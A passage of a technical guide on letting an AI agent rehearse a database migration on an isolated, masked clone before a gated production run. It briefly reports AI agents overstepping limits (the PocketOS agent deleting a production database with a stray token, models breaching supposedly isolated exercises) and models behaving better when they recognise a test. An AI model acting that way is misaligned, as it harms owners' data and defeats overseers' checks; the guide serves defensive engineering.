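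Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server. Its tokens are short-lived, are never stored in a file and work only for the projects the user selects. He says the fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that holds only if the agent can't reach Railway any other way. An agent with a command line and a forgotten token can send a request straight to the API, as the PocketOS agent did.

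Replacing secrets works better than deleting them, because many programs refuse to start without a key. Payment services usually offer test keys, which imitate a payment without moving money. The build program has to look in several places:

- settings files, home folders and the history of typed commands
- start-up scripts and environment variables
- Terraform state files
- database tables that hold keys for other services
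- saved connections from the database to other servers

Searching the copy for production secrets can catch ones that this list misses. A trusted program reads the secrets from wherever the company keeps them, then looks for each exact value on the copy's disk and in an export of its database. It should report where it found a match without revealing the secret. It won't find a password stored in compressed or encoded form, or a token that nobody recorded.

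Building a new machine from a clean image, with only the code and settings the agent needs, avoids most of this searching. It would also have helped in the PocketOS case, because an agent working on a developer's laptop can find whatever the developer has left there. According to Abdelwahab, the agent was running on the user's own machine, where the token was stored, so cleaning staging's database wouldn't have removed it.

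### Blocking outgoing traffic

The network should block all outgoing connections except those on a list. For the shop's migration, the list might contain the clone's database, the payment service's test address, a store of approved software packages and a mail catcher, which accepts emails and shows them on a web page instead of delivering them. If the agent runs inside the copy, the list also has to include the model provider.

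A list of forbidden addresses would be weaker than a list of allowed ones. Production's database may have one address for writes, another for its replica and a third that a colleague set up for reports, and a new one could appear next month. The rule must also sit outside the copied machine, for example in the cloud provider's network settings, because the agent may have administrator rights on the machine and could turn off a firewall there while investigating a failed connection.

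A firewall can't allow staging requests and block production requests if both go to the same address, because encryption hides their contents. The PocketOS agent sent its request to Railway's general API address, which serves everything in a customer's account. A firewall that lets an agent manage staging through that address also lets it send a request to delete production, and only the token's scope can block the deletion. Many payment and email services also use the same address for test and live requests, so the shop needs both restricted credentials and a restricted network.

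An allowed service can also act on production for the agent. If the list includes the shop's code repository and every change to the main branch goes live automatically, the agent can push code that deletes orders, and the release system will run it even though the agent has no route to production. Abdelwahab notes that on Railway, members who can't see the settings of a restricted environment can still trigger deployments to it with `git push`. The shop should let the agent push only to a separate branch that no automatic release uses.

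Production should also refuse connections from the copy. The production database can accept logins only from the checkout machines and a few administrators. This rule still blocks the copy if someone later opens its network by mistake.

### Stopping jobs and marking the copy

Scheduled jobs can be started by the operating system, by pg_cron in the database, by a timer in the shop's program, or by the cloud provider from outside the machine. The build program should disable the operating system's jobs on the copied disk before the first boot, start Postgres without pg_cron, and empty the tables that hold unsent emails and webhooks.

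A snapshot that includes memory is harder to handle. The copied programs resume where they were instead of starting fresh, so a program that was halfway through sending 3,000 emails tries to send the rest. It may also hold a password in memory that a search of the disk can't find. The closed network has to be in place before the copy resumes, so that the build program can stop the unwanted programs before it opens any connection.

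Next, the copy needs a mark. A person can tell a copy by a coloured banner on a web page, but a script needs something it can check before each dangerous step. The shop can keep a one-row table called `environment` in its database. On production the row contains `production`, and the build program changes it to a name such as `copy-17` on the clone. The migration script starts by asking for the name:

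`SELECT name FROM environment;`

The script continues only if the result is exactly the name that the build program gave it. It must stop on any other result, including a missing table. If the script stopped only on the word `production`, it would run on a live database that someone had forgotten to mark. A wrapper around Prisma could run the same check on the database at any address that follows `--shadow-database-url`, and accept only a database marked as disposable.

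Some obvious marks don't work because cloning copies them. Postgres gives every installation an identification number, but a block-level clone keeps its parent's number. Prisma 8 stores a marker in each database and refuses to run a migration that starts from a different version. This can stop a migration that reaches the wrong database, as Madden says, but only if the two databases are at different versions, and a fresh clone is at the same version as production. The marker is useful for detecting drift, but the shop still needs its own table.

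An agent with full rights on the clone could edit the mark, so the mark only prevents mistakes. The shop also has to change the mark if a copy becomes the production database, for example after a disaster. Otherwise scripts would treat the live database as a test copy.

### Testing the separation

A team can follow all these steps and still miss a connection. According to the newsletter The Daily Claude, Anthropic disclosed that its models had compromised three real organisations during hacking exercises that were meant to be isolated. In one run, a model reached production credentials and a database. So before the agent starts, the shop should try to write to production from the copy and confirm that the write fails.

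The write must do no harm if it succeeds. An administrator can create a table on production for this purpose alone and let every account add rows to it:

`CREATE TABLE separation_test (copy_name text, tried_at timestamptz);`

`GRANT INSERT ON separation_test TO PUBLIC;`

The second line matters because the test should fail for the right reason. If the copy's account merely lacked permission to write to this table, the result would show nothing about its access to other tables. The test then tries to add one row at production's address:

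`INSERT INTO separation_test VALUES ('copy-17', now());`

One attempt from the copy isn't enough to test both barriers, because if the network blocks it, nobody learns whether production would have accepted the password. The shop can test the two separately with an extra production account, `test_writer`, that can only add rows to this table.

| Where the test runs | Account | Expected result | What a different result means |
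|---|---|---|---|
| A machine with access to production | `test_writer` | The row appears | The address is wrong or the server is down, so the other tests prove nothing |
| The same machine | `copy_agent` | Production rejects the login | The copy's credentials work on production |
| The copy | `test_writer` | No connection | The network is open |
| The copy | `copy_agent` | No connection | The network is open, and if the row appears, both barriers have failed |

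Without the first test, a typo in production's address could be mistaken for a working firewall, because both produce a failed connection. The program should record the exact error each time, since "no connection" and "login rejected" come from different barriers. After the third test, the program removes the `test_writer` password from the copy.

Other connections need their own harmless test writes. Using the copy's cloud role, the program can try to add a label to production's database server and put a small file called `separation-test` in the invoice storage. The cloud provider should refuse both. For email, the program sends a message to a shop employee and checks that it reaches the mail catcher and not the employee's inbox. A test message in the real order queue wouldn't be harmless, because a production program would try to process it. The shop can create an empty queue with the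 same access rules and test that instead.

These tests cover only the credentials somebody thinks to try. PocketOS could have tested its staging password against production, been refused, and concluded that the two were separate, even though the domain token was still in its file. The test program should therefore run on the agent's machine, under the agent's user account, and repeat the cloud test with every token it finds there.

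The whole set takes seconds or minutes, so the build program can run it on each new copy before giving the agent a connection string. It should also run the set after any change to the network rules or the agent's permissions. If a row from a copy appears in `separation_test`, the shop should shut that copy down, cancel the credential that worked and build a new copy. Any job that started in the meantime may already have used the same route.

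## Where the copy differs from production

The shop's agent now has a masked clone with no route to production, and its migration runs there without an error. The migration can still fail on the live database. No customers use the clone, its data is some days old, and its server, settings and permissions may not match production's. Making the copy safe caused some of these differences.

### Adding the column while customers are shopping

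On the clone, adding the empty `delivery_region` column with `ALTER TABLE` takes 50 milliseconds because the command doesn't rewrite the existing rows (PostgreSQL, *ALTER TABLE*).

On production, the same command can stop the shop for ten minutes. Every command that uses a table takes a lock on it, and the lock's mode determines which other commands can use the table at the same time. According to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking*, a plain `SELECT` takes the weakest mode, ACCESS SHARE, which conflicts only with the strongest, ACCESS EXCLUSIVE. Adding a column requires ACCESS EXCLUSIVE, which conflicts with every mode. Thousands of customers can therefore read the orders table together, but the column can't be added until nobody is using the table.

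Suppose the accounts department starts a ten-minute sales report just before the migration:

1. The report holds an ACCESS SHARE lock on the orders table.
2. `ALTER TABLE` requests ACCESS EXCLUSIVE and has to wait for the report.
3. A customer opens their order history. This query could run alongside the report, but it conflicts with the lock that `ALTER TABLE` is waiting for, so it queues behind `ALTER TABLE`.
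4. Every later query on the orders table joins the same queue.
5. The report ends, `ALTER TABLE` runs for 50 milliseconds, and the queue starts to move.

In step 3, a session that is itself still waiting holds up the sessions behind it. PostgreSQL's *System Information Functions and Operators* calls this a "soft block". The blog post *all your gucs in a row lock timeout* explains that without this rule, a steady stream of readers could keep a writer waiting forever.

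At 500 queries a second, 300,000 queries are waiting when the report ends, after an average wait of five minutes. Each waiting query occupies a connection, so a server that allows 500 connections has none left after one second. Most of the queries therefore never reach the database, and pages unrelated to orders fail too.

By default, Postgres waits for a lock indefinitely. A migration can set a limit first:

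`SET lock_timeout = '2s';`

`ALTER TABLE` now gives up after two seconds. By then about 1,000 queries are waiting, and they can all run immediately once it gives up. The migration program pauses for 30 seconds and tries again. `ALTER TABLE` fails 19 times during the ten-minute report, delaying about 19,000 queries by one second on average, and succeeds on the twentieth attempt. According to the blog post, one to three seconds is a normal limit, and the retries matter more than the exact number.

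The timeout limits how long a command waits for a lock, but not how long it holds the lock. The shop's last step makes the column required, and Postgres normally reads the whole table to check for empty values while holding ACCESS EXCLUSIVE. At 400 MB a second, reading 80 GB takes 200 seconds, enough to hold up 100,000 queries. The agent can see this duration on the clone, but has to recognise that it means downtime in production. Postgres skips the check if a validated constraint already rules out empty values, and validating such a constraint doesn't stop customers from reading or writing.

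The agent can rehearse the lock conflict on its clone. In one session, it starts a transaction, reads an order and leaves the transaction open:

`BEGIN; SELECT id FROM orders LIMIT 1;`

It then runs the migration in a second session and reads an order in a third. If the third session hangs for longer than two seconds, the script has no working timeout. This query shows who is blocking whom:

`SELECT pid, pg_blocking_pids(pid), query FROM pg_stat_activity WHERE cardinality(pg_blocking_pids(pid)) > 0;`

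An agent can also cause the problem itself. Postgres normally holds a lock until the transaction ends, so an agent that reads one order inside a transaction on production keeps its lock while the model generates the next command. A migration on another connection would have to wait for that lock to be released.

### Two database outages at Railway

Railway, the host in the PocketOS case, had almost exactly this outage in December 2025, when it added a column to a heavily used table of about 1 billion rows (Dunnagan and Chen, 2025, *Incident Report*). Like the shop's, the column could be empty. The migration waited for a long-running query that held a lock on the table, and connection attempts piled up until they exceeded the database's limit. Railway's backend servers then failed their health checks and stopped receiving traffic. Once the long query finished, the migration went through immediately.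 For about eight minutes, customers couldn't log in or deploy, although their running applications stayed online.

Six weeks earlier, Railway had added a column with an index to a table of about the same size. In *Incident Report*, Chen (2025) blames the index, which Railway built without Postgres's `CONCURRENTLY` option. The build took about 30 minutes, and staff couldn't stop it because all the connections they could use were taken.

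Chen says that all queries had to wait, but the index alone doesn't fully explain that. In PostgreSQL, building an index this way blocks writes but not plain reads. If Railway added the column in the same transaction, the stronger lock needed to add it, which also blocks reads, would have lasted until the index was finished. Blocked writes could also have used up all the connections, leaving none for reads.

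A full-size clone would probably have exposed the October problem, because the index would have taken many minutes there too, but no idle clone of any size would have exposed the December one. Neither post-mortem mentions whether Railway tested the change first. After October, Chen announced new connection limits and an automatic check that rejects index builds without `CONCURRENTLY`. The check wouldn't have caught the December migration, and the connections ran out again.

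The two remedies can also conflict. Building an index concurrently involves long waits for older transactions to finish, so a two-second lock timeout is likely to cancel the build on a busy table, leaving an unusable index that someone has to find and drop. The blog post advises turning off the timeout for such builds or setting it to several minutes.

### The Cloudflare outage of November 18, 2025

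Cloudflare operates a network that carries traffic for many websites. Its outage began with a change to database permissions that worked as intended. Cloudflare (2025) gives this sequence:

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers began giving users explicit access to a second set of tables, which they could already reach indirectly.
2. A program that ran every five minutes asked the database for the columns of one table, without specifying which database it meant. After the change, the answer also included columns from the second set.
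3. The program wrote these columns into a file as "features", the traits that Cloudflare's bot detection uses to judge whether a request is automated.
4. The software that routes traffic had memory for 200 features. It normally used about 60, but the new file contained more than 200, and the software crashed.

The published numbers are incomplete. Cloudflare says only that the rows more than doubled, but twice 60 is 120, so the number of features must have more than tripled.

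Core traffic was largely flowing again by 14:30, and all systems were normal by 17:06. Diagnosis took longer because Cloudflare was updating the database cluster gradually. The program produced a good file whenever it ran on a part of the cluster that still had the old permissions, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and staff at first suspected an attack.

Cloudflare doesn't mention testing the change on a copy. The change would probably have passed on a clone of the database alone, since the permissions themselves were correct. The fault would have appeared only on a copy that included the program that wrote the file and the routing software that read it.

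The shop's new column could also break a program that the clone doesn't include. A nightly export might copy every column of the orders table into a file for the warehouse, whose program expects exactly twelve columns. The migration would succeed on the clone, but the warehouse's program would fail the morning after the migration ran in production. To find such programs, the shop can list every account that has queried the orders table in at least the past month, since some jobs run only at the end of a month. It should then run each program against the migrated clone.

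### Changes in the data

Suppose the clone comes from Sunday's snapshot and the agent tests on Wednesday. On Monday, the shop began delivering to a neighbouring country where postcodes contain only digits. The agent's rule uses the first two letters of the postcode, so it works for every order on the clone but fails on production for orders to the new country.

The agent can tell how old the clone is by comparing its newest order and latest migration with those in production. A weekly refresh is enough while the agent develops the script. On the day of the change, it should check the read-only replica's lag and then use the replica to count the orders whose postcode matches no region.

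The data also changes during the fill. At 1,000 orders an hour, customers place 11,000 new orders during the eleven-hour fill. If the checkout doesn't yet set a region and the script covers only the orders that existed at the start, the new orders have no region and the last step fails. This can't happen on a clone that receives no new orders. The shop can reproduce the failure by running a small program that keeps placing orders on the clone during the test. It can prevent the failure by having the checkout set the region for new orders before the fill begins.

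Customers also edit existing orders. Each batch of the fill locks the orders it updates until the batch commits, so a customer who corrects the address on one of those orders has to wait. At 10,000 rows a second, the wait is up to one second for a batch of 10,000 orders and up to 100 seconds for a batch of a million.

Occasionally the fill and another program each lock a row that the other needs. PostgreSQL detects this deadlock and cancels one of the transactions, but nobody can reliably predict which. Running a program that updates random orders on the clone will expose these deadlocks. Updating rows in the same sequence everywhere prevents most of them, and the script should retry any batch that PostgreSQL cancels.

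### Size, hardware and cache

The clone has as many orders as production, but its server may be faster or slower. FN2's clones, for example, don't wait for data to reach the disk, so writes there may be unrealistically fast. If production manages only 4,000 rows a second while serving customers, the fill takes 28 hours instead of 11. The shop should run the final test on the same type of server as production. A slowdown would be visible early in the time per batch, so the live script should stop if the first hundred batches take more than twice as long as expected.

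Caching also distorts timings. Postgres keeps recently used pages in memory, but a new clone's server starts with an empty cache. The first run has to read from disk, while the second may read most pages from memory. If an agent changes its script between the two runs, it may attribute a speed-up to the change when the cache caused it.

The production cache holds pages that customers use often, and the fill can push those pages out. Suppose a page takes 0.01 milliseconds to read from memory and 1 millisecond from disk. If the share of reads served from memory drops from 99% to 90%, the average read takes about 0.11 milliseconds instead of 0.02, more than five times as long. PostgreSQL's *The Cumulative Statistics System* describes counters that track access to tables and indexes by disk block, which the agent can use to compare the two servers. The agent should report the first run separately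 from later ones. Pauses between batches give customers' pages a chance to return to the cache.

### Settings, permissions and outside services

Many programs have feature switches, which turn a function on or off without a new release. Suppose the shop has switched on a new archive function for a fifth of its customers. The function copies old orders like this:

`INSERT INTO orders_archive SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = 101;`

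A feature switch may be on in production but off in the copy, so tests in the copy never run the code it controls. Suppose a shop uses a switch to turn on code that copies rows from its orders table into an archive table. If an agent adds a column to the orders table but not to the archive, Postgres rejects the copy command in production, and the test misses the error. Comparing the switches in production and the copy reveals the difference, and the program that builds the copy can load production's current values. If a switch is on for only some customers, the shop has to test with it on and off.

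**Permissions** are often broader on a clone. If the agent owns everything on its clone but the live migration runs under an account that doesn't own the orders table, the first command fails on production. Even after the migration succeeds, a reporting account with permission to read only certain columns can't read `delivery_region` until someone grants it access. The shop can catch both problems by comparing the owners and permissions in the two databases. It should run the final test under an account with the same rights as the live one but a different password.

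**Outside services** in a copy are usually test versions or imitations, which may never reject a request. Suppose the migration sends 2 million unclear postcodes to an address service. An imitation answers them all in minutes, but the real service accepts only 50 requests a second and would take about eleven hours. Counting the calls during the test and comparing the total with the provider's limits reveals the problem. The imitation should apply the same limits and sometimes return errors or no answer.

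Capacity in the cloud account can change between the test and the live run. Li and colleagues note that one agent's operation may fail because another has used up a shared quota or the last free network addresses. They therefore want an agent's view of the cloud to be live, since a snapshot soon goes out of date. The shop should check its quotas again just before it enlarges the disk.

### Manual changes missing from the Terraform files

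Suppose the shop's database slowed down during a sale, and an engineer used the provider's web portal to move it to a larger server. Nobody updated the Terraform files, so the agent's copy in the second AWS account has the old, smaller server. When Terraform enlarged the disk in production, it would also move the database back to the smaller server.

This is visible in the plan, which shows two changes instead of one. But Terraform compares only the resources it manages. If the engineer had created a firewall rule or network as a separate resource, it would appear in neither the plan nor the copy.

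*Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) uses interviews with a major cloud provider to explain why engineers bypass the infrastructure-as-code files. The portal is faster in an emergency, and trying out several settings there is easier than editing and deploying code for each. Engineers also bypass the files to set up temporary logging while they look for a fault.

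The researchers built NSync, which brings such changes back into the Terraform files:

1. It reads the provider's log of API calls, which records changes however someone made them, and discards calls that only read. In the largest test project this left an average of about 8 calls out of 3,736.
2. A language model labels each remaining call as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching a resource.
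3. NSync groups the calls by resource and works out what is left at the end. A disk that someone attached and then detached again cancels out.
4. An agent edits the Terraform files. After each edit it can request a short report of the resources that still differ, and it changes nothing in the cloud.

The tests covered 372 cases of drift in five Terraform projects on AWS, with between 47 and 1,930 resources. All the agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. NSync corrected the files on a single attempt in 80% of cases, compared with 49% for an agent with ordinary file and command-line tools. Given three attempts, NSync succeeded at least once in 97% of cases and the ordinary agent in 71%. The 80% figure is more useful for the shop, which wouldn't have the researchers' correct answer to show it which of three attempts to trust.

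The ordinary agent often misread Terraform's plan, which in the shop's case would be to go back to the smaller server. In some cases, the agent concluded that applying the old files would fix the drift, which would have erased the engineer's change. NSync's shorter report avoids this problem. When the researchers removed the report, success within three attempts on one project fell from 98% to 60%.

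The researchers created the drift by deploying altered Terraform files, but an engineer making changes by hand in a portal may leave a messier record. NSync also treats every change as one to keep. If someone opened a network port to find a fault and forgot to close it, NSync would write the open port into the files. A person has to decide which changes to keep before the agent writes them into the files.

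### Checking for drift with RIVA

An agent that looks for drift can mistake a faulty tool for a faulty server. If the tool that reads logs returns nothing, the server may have stopped or the tool may be broken. *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with two agents. One picks a property from the specification, such as "server 1 is reachable", and the other finds a way to check it and runs the check. The first agent can reach a conclusion only after a set number of checks with different tools. For the shop's disk, the agents might query the provider's interface for the size and then look at the server's monitoring data.

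The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark in which agents detect, locate and explain faults in cloud applications. They compared it with ReAct, a common design in which a single agent alternates between reasoning and using tools. To imitate a broken tool, they made it return empty text. The table shows the average success rates:

| Agent | All tools working | Log tool broken | Metrics tool broken |
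|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one check | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two checks | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three checks | 0% | 0% | 0% |

RIVA with two checks averaged 50.0% across the two broken tools, and ReAct averaged 27.3%. But a broken tool barely affected ReAct's overall score, and RIVA did better with a broken tool than without one. The results are therefore better evidence that a second check helps in general than that it protects against broken tools.

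Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of the improvement when tools work correctly to splitting the work between two agents. The second row of the table casts doubt on this, because RIVA with one check has the same two agents and does no better than ReAct. When RIVA needed three checks, it never reached a conclusion, because the benchmark didn't offer three different ways to check the same thing. A team that uses this method should let the agent report a less certain answer when it runs out of ways to check.

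The tasks covered fault diagnosis in general, so the scores don't measure how often RIVA would detect that the shop's server is larger than its Terraform file specifies. Even the best score is too low for the shop to rely on RIVA when it finds no problem. For settings that a program can read directly, an ordinary comparison is cheaper and more reliable.

### Measuring how realistic a copy is

The shop can start with versions and settings. It runs this query on the clone and on the read-only replica, and compares the results line by line:

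`SELECT name, setting FROM pg_settings ORDER BY name;`

The replica's own settings can differ from production's, so an administrator should check any difference. Some differences are deliberate, such as the clone's network address. The shop keeps a list of these with a reason for each, and any difference not on the list stops the test until someone has looked at it. The shop should compare the Postgres version, installed extensions, permissions and feature switches in the same way.

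**Query plans** show whether those differences matter. Before Postgres runs a query, it chooses a plan, such as using an index or reading the whole table. `EXPLAIN` shows the plan without running the query. The shop can compare the plans for the checkout's fifty most frequent queries on the clone and the replica. If the clone uses an index for one of them and the replica reads all 400 million orders, the clone's timing for that query can't be used to estimate its timing in production. The agent shouldn't use `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` on an update, because Postgres would carry out the update.

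**Traffic replay** simulates customer activity by running recorded production queries on the clone. The shop records an hour of queries with their exact times, about 1.8 million at 500 a second. It then clones the database as it was when the recording began and sends the queries to the clone at their original pace while the migration runs. Finally, it counts errors and queries that took longer than a second. The hour should include the ten-minute sales report, or the replay won't reveal the locking problem.

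Some replay programs wait for each answer before they send the next query, which keeps the queue shorter than it would be in production. With 50 connections, such a program never has more than 50 queries waiting, however long the table is locked. In production, customers keep sending queries during the lock, so the queue grows to 300,000. The program should therefore send each query at its recorded time, whether or not earlier ones have finished, and count the queries it can't send because no connection is free.

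Queries recorded on production contain personal data that doesn't match the masked values in a clone. A search for `ruth@example.com` finds nothing in the masked clone, so it finishes faster than it would on production. The trusted program that runs the finished script on an unmasked clone can also replay the recorded queries there and pass only the totals to the agent.

A company can also send the same requests to two systems and compare the answers. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* did this with two versions of a banking system on emulated AWS. In one set of read requests, 230 of 231 results matched, and the emulated load balancer probably caused the remaining difference. To check the tests themselves, the study also planted 16 faults in one version. The built-in checks caught 10 and tests of the system's behaviour caught 5 more, leaving one undetected.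 The shop could do the same by changing a setting, removing a permission and deleting an index on the clone, then checking which of its comparisons detect the changes.

The most direct measure is how often the copy's result predicted the live one. For each change, the shop records the expected duration, number of rows and longest delay for customers, then adds the live figures.

A short record proves little. If 20 changes in a row pass on the copy and succeed live, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). After 60 such changes, the upper limit is about 5%. The record also can't show how often changes fail on the copy but would have worked live, because the team doesn't run changes that failed the test. Recording the cause of each wrong prediction helps the team decide what to improve. Three caused by locks are a good reason to invest in traffic replay, and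 three caused by missing permissions are a good reason to compare accounts more carefully.

### Whether the agent behaves the same way on production

These measures concern the copy and the script, but the agent may also act differently on production. Evaluation reports from AI laboratories describe models that sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and in some cases behave better when they do. The shop's clone is easy to recognise because it has invented names, a mail catcher and a table containing the text `copy-17`. If an agent behaves well there, that is therefore weak evidence that it would be as careful with the live database.

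The agent may also behave differently on production because it meets errors that never occurred on the clone. After several lock timeouts, it might cancel the accounts department's report or remove the timeout from the script. The shop can test for this by causing such errors on the clone and watching what the agent does. A good result doesn't justify giving the agent wider permissions on production, because a handful of trials covers only the errors someone thought of.

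## Applying a tested change and undoing it

The shop's clone now has a delivery region for each of its 400 million orders, but production still has no `delivery_region` column. The shop shouldn't replace production with the clone or merge the clone back, because customers kept ordering while the agent was testing.

### Ten orders placed during the test

Suppose the last order in the snapshot was number 400,000,000. Customers then place ten more on production, which takes about 36 seconds at 1,000 orders an hour. The two databases now differ like this:

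| Data | Production | Clone |
|---|---|---|
| Orders up to 400,000,000 | No region | Region filled in |
| The next ten orders | Real orders | Missing, or invented by a test program |
| Customers' names | Real | Masked |

If the clone became production, the shop would lose ten orders that customers have paid for. After an eleven-hour test, it would lose 11,000. The clone's invented names would also replace the real names of all its customers.

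Copying the ten orders into the clone first is difficult because each order also reduced the stock and recorded a payment, and customers have corrected addresses on older orders in the meantime. If a test program placed orders on the clone, both databases may have an order 400,000,001, for different customers. Longoria (2025) writes in *Promoting Postgres Changes Safely From Multiple Environments to Production*, on Neon's blog, that there is no safe way to merge two databases that have changed independently.

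The shop should therefore move the script and leave the altered data behind. When the script runs on production, it fills in the ten new orders along with the rest and does not change the stock or names. Likewise, the shop should move the tested Terraform code to production and leave the enlarged test disk in the test account.

### Publishing, promoting and merging

When a user publishes an app, Replit uses a tool called drizzle-kit to apply only the development database's structural changes to production. These are changes to tables, columns, indexes and a few other objects. The shop's new column would be empty in production, so someone would still have to fill it there.

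Replit also lists what publishing leaves out, including functions, triggers and permissions. If the agent had used a trigger to set the region on new orders, the trigger would work in development and be missing in production. When a column is renamed, publishing drops the old column's data unless the user confirms that the change is a rename. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval before applying them.

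Neon's method moves everything. Longoria describes it for platforms that keep separate production and development databases:

1. The platform takes a snapshot of production, in case it has to go back.
2. It takes a snapshot of the development database.
3. It restores the development snapshot onto production. The address stays the same, and open connections drop, usually for milliseconds.
4. Neon keeps the old production database as a backup.

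Longoria's post requires that all production writes be kept, but later warns that this method loses those made after the production snapshot in step 1. It can lose more, because the development database has only the customer data from its last refresh. If the shop had last refreshed it three days earlier, promotion would remove about 72,000 orders. They would still be in the backup, but getting them back would require the merge that this method is meant to avoid.

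Dolt can merge the two versions, which would keep the ten new orders but leave them without regions. A merge can also succeed but give a wrong result. Suppose the agent fills in region RD for an order on the clone while the customer changes the order's address on production to one in region TV. The changes are in different columns, so Dolt can combine them without a conflict, leaving the order with a TV address and region RD.

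| Method | What happens to the ten orders | When it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's publishing | They stay, with an empty region | The change needs no new data, and publishing supports every object in it |
| Neon's promotion | They disappear | Production accepts no writes, or the owner can discard them |
| Dolt's merge | They stay, with an empty region | The changes on each side don't depend on each other |
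| Running the script again | They stay and get a region | Production still meets the conditions the script assumes |

Promoting a Neon branch suits a website whose editors make every change in a preview, while merging branches in Dolt suits a price list that two people edit in different places. The shop needs to run the tested script again on its production database.

### Checks before the live run

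The script that runs on production must be exactly the one that passed the final test. The program that ran that test computes a hash of the script and its settings, such as the batch size. A separate program, the runner, later executes the script only if the script and settings still match that hash. If the agent changes even a comment, the hash changes and the script must pass the test again. For the disk, Terraform can save a plan to a file and later apply that file, so it carries out the same plan the person approved.

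The runner then checks the conditions that the test relied on:

- Production's latest migration is the one that the clone had.
- No `delivery_region` column exists yet.
- The number of orders whose postcode matches no region is close to the number on the clone.
- The disk has room for the fill, and the replica has almost no backlog.

If any check fails, the runner stops before changing anything. The runner should do the checks because an agent could misread a result or skip a check.

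Next, a person sees what the change will do, in counts and names:

| Effect | Expected |
|---|---|
| Columns added | 1, `orders.delivery_region` |
| Orders filled in | 400 million, plus those placed since the snapshot |
| Orders given the region `unknown` | 40 |
| Rows deleted | 0 |
| Cloud resources changed | 1, `aws_db_instance.main`, disk from 2,000 to 3,000 GB |
| Cloud resources deleted | 0 |
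| Duration | 11 hours |

The test program produces these figures from the clone and the Terraform plan. An agent's own description of its script would be weaker evidence, since it may describe what the agent intended the script to do rather than what it did. Names matter as much as counts, because few people would recognise a production volume by its ID, which was the only identifier for the volume in the request that deleted PocketOS's database.

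The approval should cover only this hash, this database and a limited period, such as from 10 p.m. tonight to 6 p.m. tomorrow. Otherwise, someone could use it next month on a database that has changed.

The runner is an ordinary program without a language model, and it alone has the production password. The agent can submit a script and read the results, but it can't log in to production. If a lock timeout stops the run, the agent can suggest a new version, which needs its own test and approval.

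### Filling the column in batches

The runner divides the 400 million orders into 40,000 batches of 10,000. Batch 57 looks like this:

`BEGIN;`

`INSERT INTO fill_progress (batch) VALUES (57);`

`UPDATE orders SET delivery_region = region_for(delivery_postcode) WHERE id BETWEEN 560001 AND 570000 AND delivery_region IS NULL;`

`COMMIT;`

The function `region_for` contains the agent's tested postcode rule and returns `unknown` if there is no postcode. The last condition in the `UPDATE` prevents it from overwriting any region that the checkout has already set. The `fill_progress` table records finished batches, so the runner can resume where it stopped after an interruption.

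The whole change goes live in this order:

1. The runner adds the empty column, using the two-second lock timeout.
2. The shop releases checkout code that sets the region on new orders and updates it when an address changes. It goes to 1% of customers first, then to everyone.
3. The runner fills every hundredth batch. These 400 batches contain 4 million orders and take about seven minutes.
4. The runner compares those regions with the clone's. Nearly all should match, apart from orders whose address has changed since the snapshot.
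5. The runner fills the remaining batches.
6. It makes the column compulsory.

Every hundredth batch is a better first sample than the first 400 batches, which would contain only the shop's oldest orders. If the run started with those, a fault that affects recent postcodes wouldn't appear until hours later.

Step 6 takes three commands if the shop wants to avoid a long lock:

`ALTER TABLE orders ADD CONSTRAINT region_present CHECK (delivery_region IS NOT NULL) NOT VALID;`

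`ALTER TABLE orders VALIDATE CONSTRAINT region_present;`

`ALTER TABLE orders ALTER COLUMN delivery_region SET NOT NULL;`

The first command applies the rule only to new and changed rows, and the second checks the old ones. The runner should add the constraint only after the fill, because otherwise Postgres would refuse any change to an old order that left its region empty, including one made by a customer.

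During the fill, the runner watches a few measures, with limits that the shop set beforehand:

| Measure | Limit | What the runner does |
|---|---|---|
| Replica's backlog | 2,000 MB | Pauses until it has cleared |
| Time per batch | Twice the time on the clone | Stops |
| Checkout requests slower than a second | 1% over one minute | Stops |
| Free disk space | 500 GB | Stops |
| Orders given `unknown` | 50 | Stops |

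The backlog limit will probably determine how long the job takes. During the fill, the replica replays log only two-thirds as fast as production writes it, so the runner has to pause about a third of the time. This stretches the fill from 11 hours to about 17. The clone had no replica, so this delay couldn't appear in the test. The shop should correct the expected duration before anyone approves the run.

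After a stop, the runner waits for a person. No other program should read the new column until step 6 is complete, so a half-filled column does no harm. The runner can't add the column gradually, so the lock timeout in step 1 is especially important.

The runner also needs a direct connection to the database. Many hosts offer a pooled connection, which lets programs share a few database sessions. According to Replit's documentation, `SET` doesn't work reliably through its pool because each transaction may run in a different session. The runner could set a lock timeout in one session and then run `ALTER TABLE` in another without one.

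### When several agents change the same resources

Another agent might work on the orders table during the 17 hours. Postgres releases a batch's locks when the batch commits, so a second agent's migration could rename `delivery_region` between batches 57 and 58. A Postgres advisory lock, which protects a number that programs have agreed on, can cover the whole job:

`SELECT pg_try_advisory_lock(7001);`

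The runner continues only if the result is true. It then holds the lock until it disconnects, and any other runner that requests lock 7001 gets false. This works only if every migration requests the same lock number over a direct connection.

Cloud resources have no such lock across tools. Li and colleagues are building CloudWeaver to provide one. In their example, one agent tries to delete a virtual machine that another agent is also working on. If the second agent has already replaced the machine, the first may delete the replacement. If the first agent deletes the machine before then, the second finds it missing and creates a new one, so the first agent's task fails. Neither agent can learn from the provider's error message that the other exists.

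Each request to CloudWeaver goes through these steps:

1. CloudWeaver checks the request against the agent's local view, which shows only the resources that agent may see, and works out which of them the request would change.
2. It checks the request again against its current graph of all resources, since another agent may have changed something.
3. It locks the affected resources. Creating a virtual machine takes an exclusive lock on the machine and a weaker "intention" lock on the subnet that contains it. Another agent can add a different machine to that subnet, but nobody can delete the subnet.
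4. It reserves capacity. If a subnet has ten free addresses and two agents ask for six each, only one request can go ahead.
5. It forwards the request to the provider, or holds or rejects it and tells the agent which resource is in conflict and what the other agent is trying to do.

Li and colleagues tested this on Azure with six operations from three agent sessions. Two of the sessions each added a subnet to the same network, and Azure doesn't allow two such additions at the same time.

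| Method | Time | Operations completed |
|---|---|---|
| One operation at a time | 33.03 seconds | 6 of 6 |
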